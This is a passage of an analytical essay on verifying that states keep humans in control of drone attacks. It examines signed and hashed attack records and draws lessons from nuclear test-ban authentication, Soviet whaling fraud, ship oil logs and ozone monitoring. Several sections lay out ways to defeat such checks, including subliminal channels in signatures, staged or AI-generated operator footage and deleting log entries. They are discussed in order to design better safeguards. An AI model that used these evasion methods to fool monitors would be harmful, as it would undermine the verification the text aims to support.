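The 2013 paper exempts only human-supervised systems that intercept incoming missiles and shells to protect a vehicle or place with people in it. If a person has time to react, the system must wait for a decision until further delay would be unsafe. It may never attack people autonomously. Kendall (2026), a former US Air Force secretary, doubts that such limits can hold in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*. He points out that an autonomous air defence system can also engage a civilian airliner, so calling it defensive does little to rule out attacks on civilians.

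Gubrud and Altmann want safeguards on these exempt systems too, to show that accountable people supervised them. But inspectors cannot apply the scheme's most useful check, that a command came before the shot, to a weapon that fires without one. They would have to use the weapon's sensor data to establish that the target was an incoming projectile and that there was no time to wait for a command. These data would show how well the defence detects and tracks missiles, which a navy is likely to guard more closely than a video of an operator's hands. Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers should still investigate how to include such systems.

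Altmann calls the scheme's extra cost negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons, but he gives no figures. Armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, so they would need to add only the hashing software, which is widely used, the glass boxes and a way to read them out. His estimate is more convincing for a large drone that flies hundreds of missions than for a cheap one that flies once, though the variant for self-destroying weapons may help because a single console with its glass box could serve many drones. The estimate also leaves out the cost of inspectors, who would have to visit bases and check boxes in every member state.

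### Five premises

Gubrud and Altmann do not set out their argument as a series of premises, but it needs five. An audit of attack records can assure a rival government that a state is keeping to human control if all of the following are true:

1. The records are genuine, meaning that they describe what actually happened at the console and on the weapon.
2. The records are complete, meaning that every attack covered by the rule has one.
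3. The records are relevant, meaning that their content can settle whether a person selected the target and decided to attack.
4. The host can disclose the records at a cost, including the cost in secrecy, that it will tolerate.
5. The treaty organization can check the records in time for other states to respond.

The proposal focuses mostly on showing that records are genuine. Together, hashes, glass boxes and inspections guard well against later changes, but much less well against a video that was staged from the start. To prevent staging, the proposal relies on the difficulty of forging several kinds of data at once. Altmann asks for a systematic study of possible cheating and countermeasures.

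A hash can ensure that a single file is complete, because a missing minute of video would change the code, but it cannot show that every attack has a file. Altmann therefore overstates what the hash can do about completeness when he writes that it could ensure that the information handed over is "correct and complete". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which deals with logs of what AI programs do, proves the general point that leaving a forbidden action out of the log changes neither the signed entries nor the codes deposited elsewhere.

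The scheme's better safeguard against missing records is the recorder on the weapon, provided that it senses shots independently and that the host has registered the weapon. The proposal also includes inspections of bases, observation of military exercises, internet searches and witness interviews to find weapons and attacks outside the system. It would legally require soldiers and citizens to report violations. Gubrud adds that national intelligence should notice any secret programme large enough to threaten other states. These measures make catching a violator more likely, but they do not show that the records are complete.

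The 2013 paper addresses whether the records would be relevant evidence of compliance, mostly by proposing a tighter rule. It criticises the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons for not making clear what an operator must do to "select" a target. The operator might have to move a cursor over it, or might only have to say "Go" when the computer offers a single candidate. The paper suggests that a treaty require an unmistakable action to select the target wherever there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. A camera can record both actions. But the paper also calls for the commander to have enough information to judge the attack lawful without relying on the machine's own assessment, and it does not explain how an inspector could tell from a recording whether the commander had that information.

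They defend the premise about disclosure by pointing to the design, in which the host keeps its records, discloses them late, and deposits only codes in the meantime. The 2013 paper also suggests that a state could reveal only selected details, although a single hash can be checked only against the whole file. The authors openly assume that states would accept inspections, extra recording and monitoring devices if the information revealed were strictly limited and the cost not excessive. In return, a state could refute false accusations and encourage others to comply. In 2024, Altmann called political will the main problem.

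The premise about timing receives the least argument. Gubrud writes that the ability to verify compliance in suspected cases "should be a sufficient deterrent". This may be right for a state that fears exposure. But verification is usually expected to detect a violation early enough for the other parties to act, and a war may be over before the organization asks for the records. For a serious violation, the 2013 paper lists private talks, formal consultations, the Security Council and, as a last resort, withdrawal from the treaty.

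### Untested since 2024

Altmann ended his 2024 article with a research programme. Computer scientists and engineers would first develop the glass boxes, the algorithms and the link to the treaty organization, and test them in simulations. Tests on real hardware would follow, which would require governments to cooperate, as the United Kingdom and Norway, among others, have done in trials of methods for verifying nuclear disarmament. No prototype, simulation or detailed critique of the scheme appears to have come out since. Gubrud had already complained in 2014 that the original paper had "not received wide recognition". Few people seem to have tried to break the design, so the lack of published objections is weak evidence that it is sound.

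The closest later proposal is from Kallenborn, who does not mention the scheme but suggests examining drones that have crashed or been shot down. This would also check conduct after the fact, but without the host's help. A drone that cannot receive remote commands very probably operated autonomously, and one without a specialised AI chip very probably did not. Recovered flight logs, images and video may give further clues, as may reactions too fast for a person. However, military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and hundreds of drones following preset satellite-navigation routes can look like an autonomous swarm. Examining wrecks would still complement the Gubrud–Altmann scheme well. A suspicious wreck would give the treaty organization grounds to request a record, and the record could clear a wrongly suspected host.

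Other recent proposals apply controls before an attack. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the possibility that states could prove to each other that their drones are configured to require a human in the loop. This would address the weakness that Gubrud and Altmann set out to avoid, but it would show only how a drone is configured, not what it did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) combines the two approaches. An approved mission plan is cryptographically sealed, and the drone carries some of the plan's rules on board and returns signed records of its decisions when it reconnects. Such a drone could log its decisions while out of contact, whereas the Gubrud–Altmann scheme needs a working link at the time of the attack. However, the paper's worked example is a search-and-rescue aircraft, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a second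 paper.

Diplomats have not taken up the idea of attack records either. In early 2026, some participants in discussions of a draft text on autonomous weapons objected that it no longer included previously agreed language on traceability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to act.

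## Whether a record is genuine

A record is authentic if it comes from the device it names and nobody has altered it since. An authentic record can still give a false account of what happened, for example if a genuine camera films a staged scene. IETF's *DRIP Auth Formats* (2022), a draft internet standard for drones that broadcast their identity, likewise states that an observer who has checked the signature can trust the signed content "but not the context of it".

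Older monitoring instruments have this weakness too. A 1985 survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists camouflage, decoupling and falsified records among the ways to defeat them. Decoupling means setting off a nuclear device in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. A nearby seismometer then accurately measures a small tremor, so the monitor receives authentic data that badly understate the size of the explosion.

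### Seismometers on a rival's soil

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked for years on how two governments that expect each other to lie could both trust the same stream of data, with a ban on nuclear tests in mind. According to *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, verifying such a ban would take extensive networks of seismometers inside the monitored country, and even these might not identify every explosion. The monitoring country feared that the host would replace the readings with ones recorded on a day without an explosion, and the host feared that the seismic stations would transmit other intelligence along with the readings.

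Protecting the sensors was fairly easy. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a design in which engineers put seismometers in a steel tube and sealed the tube in a drill hole with concrete. Any attempt to dig it out would shake the seismometers and be detected. But the data had to leave the country over lines that the host controlled.

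Encrypting everything would have stopped the host from altering the data, but it would also have kept the host from knowing what the station was sending. Simmons wanted authentication without secrecy, in which the host can read every message but cannot produce one that the monitor would accept. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a small example in which each message is a 48-bit number followed by 16 zeros, and the station encrypts all 64 bits. When the monitor decrypts a genuine message, the 16 zeros appear. If a forger without the key sends a made-up block, it has only a 1 in 2¹⁶ (65,536) chance of decrypting to a message that ends in 16 zeros.

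In older ciphers, the same key encrypts and decrypts. A host that held the key could check each message, but it could also forge one. The monitor would therefore have to withhold the key until each message was sent, and the host would have to trust until then that nothing was hidden inside. The monitor also holds the key, so it could forge a record of an explosion and accuse the host, and no outsider could tell which of them had made the record. *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, by Mukhortova and Afonin, compares methods for protecting data from on-site inspections under the test ban. It recommends shared-key codes for bulk data because they are fast, but signatures for critical evidence because a shared key still cannot prove to a third party who sent something.

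Public-key signatures, which appeared in the late 1970s, solved most of this. The station holds the secret key, and both governments hold the public one. The host can read the data before the station transmits them, and neither side can forge them as long as the secret key exists nowhere outside the station. If the monitor built the station and kept a copy of the key, it could still forge data. A government embarrassed by a signed message could also claim that the official in charge of the key had defected and faked it. The station was therefore to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it.

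Simmons later linked two or more authentication channels, so that each participant had to trust only the part it had contributed. A forgery would then require all the parties to conspire. In his 1988 account of the work, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons reports "a complete technical solution". However, he assumes that cheats can attack only the data, by forging, modifying or resending them, so the solution does not cover a host that deceives the sensor.

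### Messages hidden in a signature

The host can read a signed message, but the signature looks like random digits, and Simmons found that a signer can hide a second message there. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery to an American plan of 1978. The United States considered shuffling Minuteman missiles (100 of them, according to Anderson) among 1,000 silos so that the Soviet Union would not know which silos to attack. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether it held a missile, in a single signed bit that passed through an American facility on its way to Moscow. The Soviet Union would learn how many missiles there were, but not where they were. Ten extra bits hidden in the signature would ruin the plan, because they are enough to give each of 1,024 silos its own number.

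Some signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so the same message has many valid signatures. The sensor could try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature encoded its silo number, which would take about a thousand attempts. The Americans would see a valid signature on a permitted message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel, and his 1985 paper describes schemes in which the hidden message can be as long as the open one. The United States never used the shuffling plan. According to *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), a blog post, Simmons attributed this to cost, not to the flaw.

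The simplest remedy is a signature scheme, such as basic RSA, that allows only one signature for each message, so the signer has nothing to choose. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, offers another, in which the host acts as an "active warden" and mixes its own random numbers into the traffic instead of just reading it. This scrambles any hidden pattern but still lets the monitor confirm where the message came from. Desmedt notes that a station could also leak information through tiny variations in the timing or strength of its signal, which need separate countermeasures.

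A weapon recorder supplied by a rival or the treaty organization could be rigged to leak the host's secrets through the hashes it sends. If the recorder picks the random number added to each record before hashing, it could try different numbers until the hash encodes the drone's coordinates. The host should therefore pick the number itself. It can then recompute the hash to check that the recorder has sent nothing else.

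### How the test-ban network signs its data

The network that detects nuclear tests is the largest working example of these ideas. Its treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force, because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. The stations therefore run provisionally. They detect shocks in the ground, the sea and the air, or sample the air for radioactive material. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. The work has continued despite strained relations. In February 2024, three months after Russia withdrew its ratification, the CTBTO invited bids to upgrade the seismic station at Norilsk in Siberia.

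Station operators in the host countries look after the test ban treaty's monitoring equipment day to day, so the network has to guard against tampering by a host that could benefit from it. A scheme for weapon recorders would face the same problem. The Sandia study *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), also from Sandia, recommended signing the commands sent to stations too, since a forged command could do as much damage as forged data. It also recommended spreading control of the keys among several parties.

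Signing now begins in the digitizer, the instrument that turns the sensor's signal into numbers. Guralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual* describes how one digitizer generates a pair of keys, signs each block of data with the secret one, and labels the block so the receiver knows which key to check it against. The receiver also needs a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular station. The CTBTO scheduled a course for April 2026 to teach station staff to generate keys and install certificates on digitizers from three manufacturers.

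The treaty's secretariat must certify each station before it joins the network. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues describe in *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations* how Sandia prepared American stations for certification around 2000. Engineers tested the sensors, reviewed site security and ran some stations for at least three months to look for gaps in the data. They then staged a mock inspection, in which they cut the power, restarted the system, blocked the satellite time signal and changed the keys remotely. They also checked that the station stored data during a communications failure and sent it afterwards. Authentication had been "problematic", partly because operators and manufacturers had no detailed specification to follow.

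Certification also has to be repeated after major changes. In 2025, the CTBTO revalidated ten stations and one system for detecting radioactive gases, and more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support. This work is manageable for some 300 fixed sites but would be unworkable for hundreds of thousands of drones. A treaty organization would therefore have to approve a type of recorder once and then check samples.

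### Equipment that both sides must trust

*Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a 2019 Sandia paper by Brotz, describes two tests for equipment used in disarmament inspections. In certification, which here differs from the certification of test-ban stations, the host checks that the equipment is safe to have in its facilities and will not reveal secrets outside the agreement. In authentication, the monitor checks that the equipment gives correct data and that nobody has modified it to show false compliance. Both governments want equipment that does what they agreed and has "no additional functionality".

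Inspectors can check a simple device by looking inside or taking an X-ray, but they have to compare software with something they already trust. They can check an installed program against an approved copy bit by bit, or by comparing hashes, and any difference counts as a failure. But someone must first establish that the approved copy does everything in the agreed requirements and nothing more. Brotz expects checking the copy against the requirements to leave some doubt, and writes that in many cases the tools for it are still a research topic or do not exist.

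Whether inspectors can trust a piece of equipment depends less on who made it than on who last had sole access to it. Under Brotz's rule, a device bought from a shop counts as the host's if the host had it before the inspection. A glass box on a drone spends months in the host's possession, so it would always count as the host's equipment, even if the treaty organization had built it. Inspectors would have to authenticate it again at every visit before relying on anything it held, unless trusted chips could verify its software between visits.

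Designers of the test-ban stations proposed that one side build several devices and the other take a sample apart to look for hidden functions. Suppose a host makes 1,000 glass boxes and rigs ten of them. If inspectors dismantle 100 at random, they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one rigged box. If the host rigs only one, for a single operation, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Sampling therefore protects better against routine cheating than against cheating in a single important operation.

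The host also needs a chance to review data before a rival sees them. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a "Red Box" for monitoring nuclear warheads, which checks that data came from genuine monitoring equipment, signs them and passes them to the host for review. The host then forwards them to the monitor, who can tell from the signature whether they have been changed. The same sequence would suit attack records. Before either side relied on such a box, people would need to test it by trying to defeat it. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, by specialists in finding weaknesses in security devices, reports that measures that only look protective are common, including in nuclear safeguards.

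### Fabrication before the hash

A hash protects a record only once a copy of the hash is out of the host's reach. In the attack-record scheme, when this happens depends on how far the monitor trusts the glass boxes. If the box on the weapon is sound, the host has only the time between the command and the arrival of the identifier to falsify the record, which was 14 seconds in Monday's attack. If the monitor trusts nothing until the codes reach the treaty organization, the host has between a day and six months, depending on how the organization collects them. Seismic stations in the test-ban network must deliver their data within five minutes. Armed forces could come close to this by sending a code every few minutes whether or not they had attacked anyone, so that the traffic would not reveal an attack.

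A short window helps less if the host prepares the forgery in advance. A seismometer measures ground motion, which is hard to fake, but the host controls the whole room where the operator's console stands. The video on the operator's screen would need no forging, because the drone actually sends it. The command log is only a few lines of text, so it would be easy to forge. The remaining record, the camera view of the operator's hands, always shows the same console from the same angle, so a host could film several hundred real button presses and have a program insert one at the right second.

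AI-generated video would make such a forgery harder to spot. An auditor might notice a clip reused in two records, but a model trained on footage from the console could produce a new clip for each attack. Generated video would also weaken Gubrud and Altmann's defence, which relies on the difficulty of forging several kinds of data consistently, because one program could generate the log and the matching hand movement together. The danger is greatest for footage of the operator. The weapon's record of the launch is harder to fake if the recorder senses the shot directly.

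A camera that signs its own images would stop the host from swapping the video on its way to the hashing software, but the host could still point the camera at another screen. The treaty organization could also publish a new random number every minute and require a lamp on the console to flash a pattern derived from it. A clip made the day before would show the wrong flashes. A host that can generate video before the hash leaves its control could add the right ones, so the random number helps only if the hash leaves quickly. Neither measure helps if the host makes no record of an attack.

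### Whose clock

The scheme's most useful check compares the time the console recorded a command with the time the weapon recorded a launch, so somebody has to set both clocks. Test-ban stations take their time from GPS satellites, and Sandia's engineers measured the timing error by feeding the digitizer a signal synchronised to GPS. On a drone, the host controls the antenna and could supply a false signal. In wartime, the enemy may also jam or imitate GPS, and some governments would object to a recorder that depended on American satellites.

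A sealed clock inside the recorder needs no outside signal, but it drifts. A quartz clock that runs fast by one part in a million is wrong by less than a tenth of a second after a day. After six months it is wrong by about 16 seconds, which is longer than the two seconds between command and launch in Monday's attack.

The order of two events is easier to prove than their exact times. If the console sent a short signed code with the attack command, the weapon's recorder could log the code's arrival and then the shot on a single clock, and their order would be clear even if that clock was wrong. Gubrud and Altmann's identifier may reach the weapon after the launch, so their scheme would need a second, earlier code to show this order.

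### How signatures age

Altmann expects the treaty organization to ask for records within about a year, but a dispute over an attack could continue for decades. By then a secret key may have leaked, or mathematicians may have learned to forge the signature. J. M. Pollard broke one of the two signature schemes used in Simmons's paper on subliminal channels within a week of its presentation. More often, a scheme weakens over years. In 1990, Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* described a chip that would make signatures with 512-bit numbers. In 1999, researchers factored a 512-bit number, which is enough to forge an RSA signature of that size.

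A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that are now common. The US standards agency has standardised replacements, including ML-DSA, which relies on hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). It published the ML-DSA standard in August 2024, after a public selection process in which outside cryptographers tried to break the candidates. American agencies urge organisations to switch well before a quantum computer that powerful exists.

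Cryptographers have had less time to attack the lattice methods than RSA, so these replacements could also be broken. A recorder designed today should therefore let its owners replace the signature method, and it could sign each record with two unrelated methods. SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions, is a good candidate for the second. Intelligent CISO's *What is the status of quantum-safe digital signatures?* notes that it inspires high confidence but produces large signatures and needs more computing power. Its smallest signatures are about 8 kilobytes, which is negligible next to several minutes of video but a burden for a seismic station that signs data all day.

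Archives can also renew a signature before it becomes easy to forge. A time-stamping service uses a newer method to sign a hash of the record and its old signature together, and repeats this whenever a method begins to look weak. This proves that the old signature existed while it was still hard to forge. Hospitals have a similar need, and ISO's *Health informatics* (2025) provides for long-term signature formats in medical archives.

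In an arms control scheme, the treaty organization holds only the hash code and has never seen the file, so it cannot compute a new code itself. The host would have to deposit a second code for the same file, made with a stronger hash function, before the old function weakens. At the audit, the file must match both codes. To switch files at the renewal, the host would need a different file that matches the old code, and nobody can find one while the old function is sound. The protection lapses if the host misses the deadline, so a treaty would have to set a renewal date and treat a missing renewal as a breach.

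Deposited hashes also limit the harm if a signature method fails without warning. Someone who had broken the method could sign a new version of an old attack record, but could not make it match the hash that the treaty organization had received years earlier.

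## Whether the records are complete

A set of records is complete if every event that should have produced a record did so. Inspectors can test whether a record is genuine by examining it, but to find out that a record is missing, they first have to learn about the event from some other source. Cryptography can stop a host from secretly removing a record already in a log, but it cannot make the host log an event.

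### What a chained log reveals

The simplest protection is to number the entries. If a log runs 1, 2, 4, 5, somebody has removed the third entry. But a host that controls the log can renumber the remaining entries. A hash chain prevents this by calculating each entry's code from its contents and the previous entry's code, so the last code depends on every entry in the log.

Suppose a drone's log records how many missiles it fired on each of five days. In a simplified chain of codes that starts from 0, each new code is three times the previous code plus the number of missiles fired that day.

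| Entry | Missiles fired | Code | Code if the host deletes entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **2** | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| **3** | 4 | 25 | deleted |
| **4** | 1 | 76 | 22 |
| **5** | 3 | 231 | 69 |

If the treaty organization received the code 231 on the fifth day, the host cannot later present the shorter log, which ends in 69. The host could easily invent other entries that also end in 231, so a real chain uses a function such as SHA-256.

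The chain protects only entries that a deposited code already covers. If the host deposits nothing until the fifth day, it can drop the third entry on the fourth day. It can also cut off the end of the log. If the last code it deposited was 25, it can discard entries 4 and 5 and claim that the drone stayed on the ground. Daily deposits would prevent this if the log also gains an entry on days when the drone does not fire.

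Long chains are slow to check. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* estimates that proving that one entry belongs to a chain of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data. Their own design needs 3 kilobytes. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and so on until one code remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the host supplies the entry and one neighbouring code from each level, or about 27 codes for 80 million entries. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Such a log is append-only, because it will fail the next check if anyone removes or changes an old entry. Auditors must run the checks, and they must also compare the codes they receive, because a dishonest host could show different auditors different versions of the log.

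Crosby and Wallach assume that devices report events correctly, and warn that insiders may want to carry out "unlogged activities". If a second drone that never had a recorder fired a missile on the third day, the first drone's chain would still end in 231 and pass every test. Only evidence from outside the log could reveal the attack. Several older treaties have depended on such evidence.

### Whales missing from the statistics

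The whaling convention of 1946 required its members to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they caught. The Soviet Union signed it and began falsifying its reports in 1948. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, about one in three. In the Antarctic, the fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported 2,710, and killed 3,368 southern right whales, a protected species, but reported four.

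The fleets were trying to meet production targets that Moscow set with little regard for how many whales were left. Crews that met the targets earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salaries. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets, and in 1966 the inspectors on one fleet recorded that 4,391 of its 6,006 catches broke the rules. Their report stayed secret, while the International Whaling Commission received false figures.

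The Soviet Union also designed its false figures to agree with each other. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015), in *What's the catch?*, describe how Soviet reports recorded two or three small whales as one or two larger ones, so that the catch would match the declared oil production. Comparing catch with oil could not expose the fraud, because the Soviet Union supplied both numbers.

Outsiders could see signs of the fraud at the time. Two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in two Antarctic seasons between 1959 and 1961, and whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand soon had to close for lack of whales. Soviet fleets returned two tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks, but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Sidney Holt, one of three scientists assessing whale stocks for the Commission, noticed that other countries' catches per unit of effort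 were falling steadily while the Soviet figures were "all over the place". The three ignored most of the Soviet data, but no government formally objected. The convention had no procedure for reporting another country's violations, and Norway feared that an accusation would drive the Soviet Union out.

The true numbers emerged only after the Cold War. The Russian scientist Alexey Yablokov revealed the fraud in 1994, and researchers later found secret industry reports in a Vladivostok archive. *Stretching the truth* draws on 51,476 individual catch records that a Soviet biologist, Dmitry Tormosov, preserved from one fleet. The Soviet Union had kept accurate data for its own research. A state that cheated on a weapons treaty would probably keep accurate records for its own commanders too, but other states could not rely on seeing them in time.

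Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships in 1954. The Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, delayed the scheme until 1972, and at one point insisted that the observers on its ships come only from communist countries. Under the final arrangement, the Soviet Union and Japan placed observers on each other's fleets.

The large-scale Soviet fraud ended, and Japan's reports changed too. In 1968 and 1969, Japan reported that 97.3 per cent of the female sperm whales its North Pacific fleets killed were at least the legal minimum length. According to the secret Soviet reports, only 6.6 per cent of the females Soviet fleets killed in the same ocean were that long. Japan also reported 141 females of 12.5 metres or more in 1969, but only two in 1973 and 1974 combined, when observers were on board. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that Japan systematically falsified the lengths.

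The observers still missed some violations, partly because one person could not watch the deck day and night. *New data on Soviet catches of blue (Balaenoptera musculus) and right whales* documents that Soviet whalers killed 17 blue whales off the American west coast between July and September 1972 and did not report them. Some Japanese observers also knew about illegal Soviet catches and kept quiet, while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Mutual verification is unreliable when both sides profit from the same violation. Military rivals have less reason to protect each other, but a treaty organization should not let a state choose inspectors from its allies or its weapons customers.

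Testing whale meat on sale is another way to find gaps in records. Norway and Japan keep registers of DNA from legally caught whales, so meat that matches no entry probably came from an unrecorded catch. Surveys of shops in Japan and South Korea have repeatedly found meat from illegally caught species. *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales* includes a request for access to Japan's register, which outsiders need to make the comparison.

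### Oil record books

The MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships relies on a similar log. Oily water collects in the bottom of a ship, and the crew may pump it overboard only after a separator has cleaned it to no more than 15 parts of oil per million. The crew must enter each discharge in an oil record book, which port inspectors can examine.

Schuler (2026), in *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges*, reports that from June to September 2024, engineers on the container ship *MSC Samira III* bypassed the separator by having oily water pumped out through the sewage system, and left the discharges out of the record book. They then began running fresh water through the oil monitor while the oily water went overboard. The monitor was genuine and its readings were accurate, but it was measuring the fresh water instead of the discharge. Two companies pleaded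 guilty in the United States.

Many such cases come to light because a crew member talks. In one prosecution described by the US Department of Justice, a seaman sent the Coast Guard videos of a discharge and the oil on the water, and another handed over a recording of an officer discussing it. In another case, according to the department, a chief engineer tried to prevent exposure by destroying printouts from the alarm system, telling subordinates to delete evidence from their phones, and preparing a document to discredit the whistleblower.

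American courts can award informants up to half of the fine. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, analysed 100 prosecutions from 1993 to 2017. It credits whistleblowers with 76 per cent of the successful cases and says 205 people received about $33 million. Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012) cites a lower Justice Department figure, just over half, and argues that the rewards tempt sailors to gather evidence for months and wait for an American port instead of reporting at once. Both figures cover only prosecuted cases, so they do not show how much dumping goes undetected.

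Drone crews would be much less likely to come forward than sailors. A sailor with a video on his phone eventually reaches a foreign port, where the authorities may protect and pay him, but a drone operator usually works on a base at home and could go to prison for revealing military secrets.

### Measuring the air

Scientists discovered illegal production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, without help from the producers. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to end nearly all production by 2010, and afterwards they reported almost none. But anyone with the right instruments can measure the CFC-11 in the air and calculate how much is still being emitted. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* puts the rise in emissions between the early and middle 2010s at about 30 per cent, or roughly 15,000 tonnes a year, too much to explain without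 new production.

The calculation was difficult because old refrigerators and insulating foams still leak CFC-11 made before the ban. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* explains this legal source, which researchers had to estimate before they could blame illegal factories for the rest. According to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, eastern China accounted for around 60 per cent of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) found in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that production there then fell in 2017 and 2018, perhaps because Chinese industry and officials responded to the findings. Nobody located the source of the whole increase. The University of Bristol reports that the treaty's parties began extending measurements to more regions.

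This method works even if a government reports in good faith but does not know about a hidden factory. It depends on the gas spreading far beyond the country that made it. A drone's software leaves no such trace, although the explosion it causes does.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Until 1991, nuclear inspectors in Iraq mostly checked what the government had declared. They visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but the declared facilities covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA (1992). After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered far more intrusive inspections. According to an IAEA report, Iraqi staff removed equipment after the chief inspector had ordered them to leave everything in place. Photographs linked the equipment to uranium enrichment, and the inspectors concluded that Iraq had a secret enrichment programme.

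Over the next two years, the agency's governing bodies confirmed that the agency must check whether declarations are complete as well as correct. Inspectors began to look for traces outside declared buildings. In November 1993, an IAEA team collected water, sediment and living organisms at 15 places along the Tigris and Euphrates, because a hidden nuclear plant can contaminate a river downstream. States can now accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

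The agency limits its conclusions to what its access allows it to check. In its statement for 2006, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, it concluded that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 78 states that had full safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. It made no claim about undeclared material in those states. Similarly, a treaty organization that had checked only deposited attack records could report that people had controlled the recorded attacks, but not that the state had obeyed the treaty.

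### Finding attacks that have no record

Whale populations, sailors' phones, the atmosphere and photographs all exposed omissions in official records because the record-keepers did not control this evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to rules on large-scale AI computing. They treat checking declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones as separate tasks, and suggest whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence for both.

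To test whether attack records are complete, outsiders need only show that an attack took place. A villager who saw an explosion cannot know whether a person chose the target, but can say where and when the explosion happened. The host must then produce the matching record. The treaty organization could not find that record alone, because the deposited identifiers contain times but no places. If a state carried out 5,000 drone attacks a day, there would be three or four every minute, so almost any explosion would match the time in some identifier. The host would have to name one identifier and open its record, and could not use the same record to explain two explosions.

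These comparisons could also give a rough estimate of how many records are missing. Suppose investigators use news videos, hospital reports and witnesses to list 200 attacks, and the host can produce records for 190. If the list is a fair sample, about 95 per cent of attacks have records. But a host that wanted to use autonomous weapons secretly would choose places with few witnesses, such as the open sea, so the sample would probably miss the attacks that matter most.

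Inspectors can also count the weapons themselves. Altmann suggests that states exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely operated weapons, as European states have done for tanks and other conventional arms. The weapons register in the 2013 proposal would work like the unique identifiers under New START and would also let inspectors recognise a drone that the host had not declared.

Inspectors can check munitions the way a shop checks its stock. Suppose a base has 400 missiles in January, receives 120 more, and has 390 in June, so 130 are gone. If attack records cover 118 and documented tests cover eight, four are unaccounted for. They may have been faulty or gone to another base, but the host would have to explain them. The method suits expensive missiles with serial numbers. It would work badly for drones that drop grenades, because infantry use the same grenades and rarely account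 for each one.

### What wreckage can show

Kallenborn proposes examining wrecked drones because he thinks arms control for autonomous weapons should focus on their use rather than their production. Autonomous weapons are easier to make than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which need special materials and skills. Hobbyists have already built paintball turrets that fire autonomously. Heavy drone losses would give investigators plenty of wrecks to examine, and organisations such as Conflict Armament Research already trace the parts of recovered weapons to their makers.

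If a treaty required every drone to carry a numbered recorder, a wreck that had never had one would be direct evidence of attacks or flights outside the system, and investigators would not need to read the drone's software to establish this. If one drone in 100 lacked a recorder, a random sample of 300 wrecks would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But the enemy usually reaches the wreck first and has a motive to remove the recorder, so neutral investigators would need to know who had held the wreck since the crash.

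Finding out whether the drone chose its own target is harder. A drone with a specialised AI chip or a program that recognises objects may use it only to stay on a target that a person selected. The absence of such a chip may also prove less than Kallenborn thinks, since the hobbyists' turrets suggest that a simple autonomous weapon may not need one. Examiners may have reference copies of a commercial drone's software, but they generally lack these for military drones, which may also have encryption and self-destruct charges. Kallenborn asks governments and private groups to fund research into drone forensics.

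Examining even an intact drone may establish only what it could do. In 2021, a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could carry the technology. An examination that confirmed the capability would therefore not have settled the dispute over how the drone was used.

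### Speed, swarms and secret orders

The behaviour of a drone in combat can also suggest autonomy. On a remotely operated drone, the video has to reach the operator, the operator has to react, and the command has to travel back. Suppose a vehicle drives out of a tunnel and the drone fires half a second later, although its satellite link takes a second each way. The operator could not have seen the vehicle before the drone fired, but may have ordered the shot in anticipation. Observers would also need sensors that had accurately recorded when the vehicle appeared and when the drone fired.

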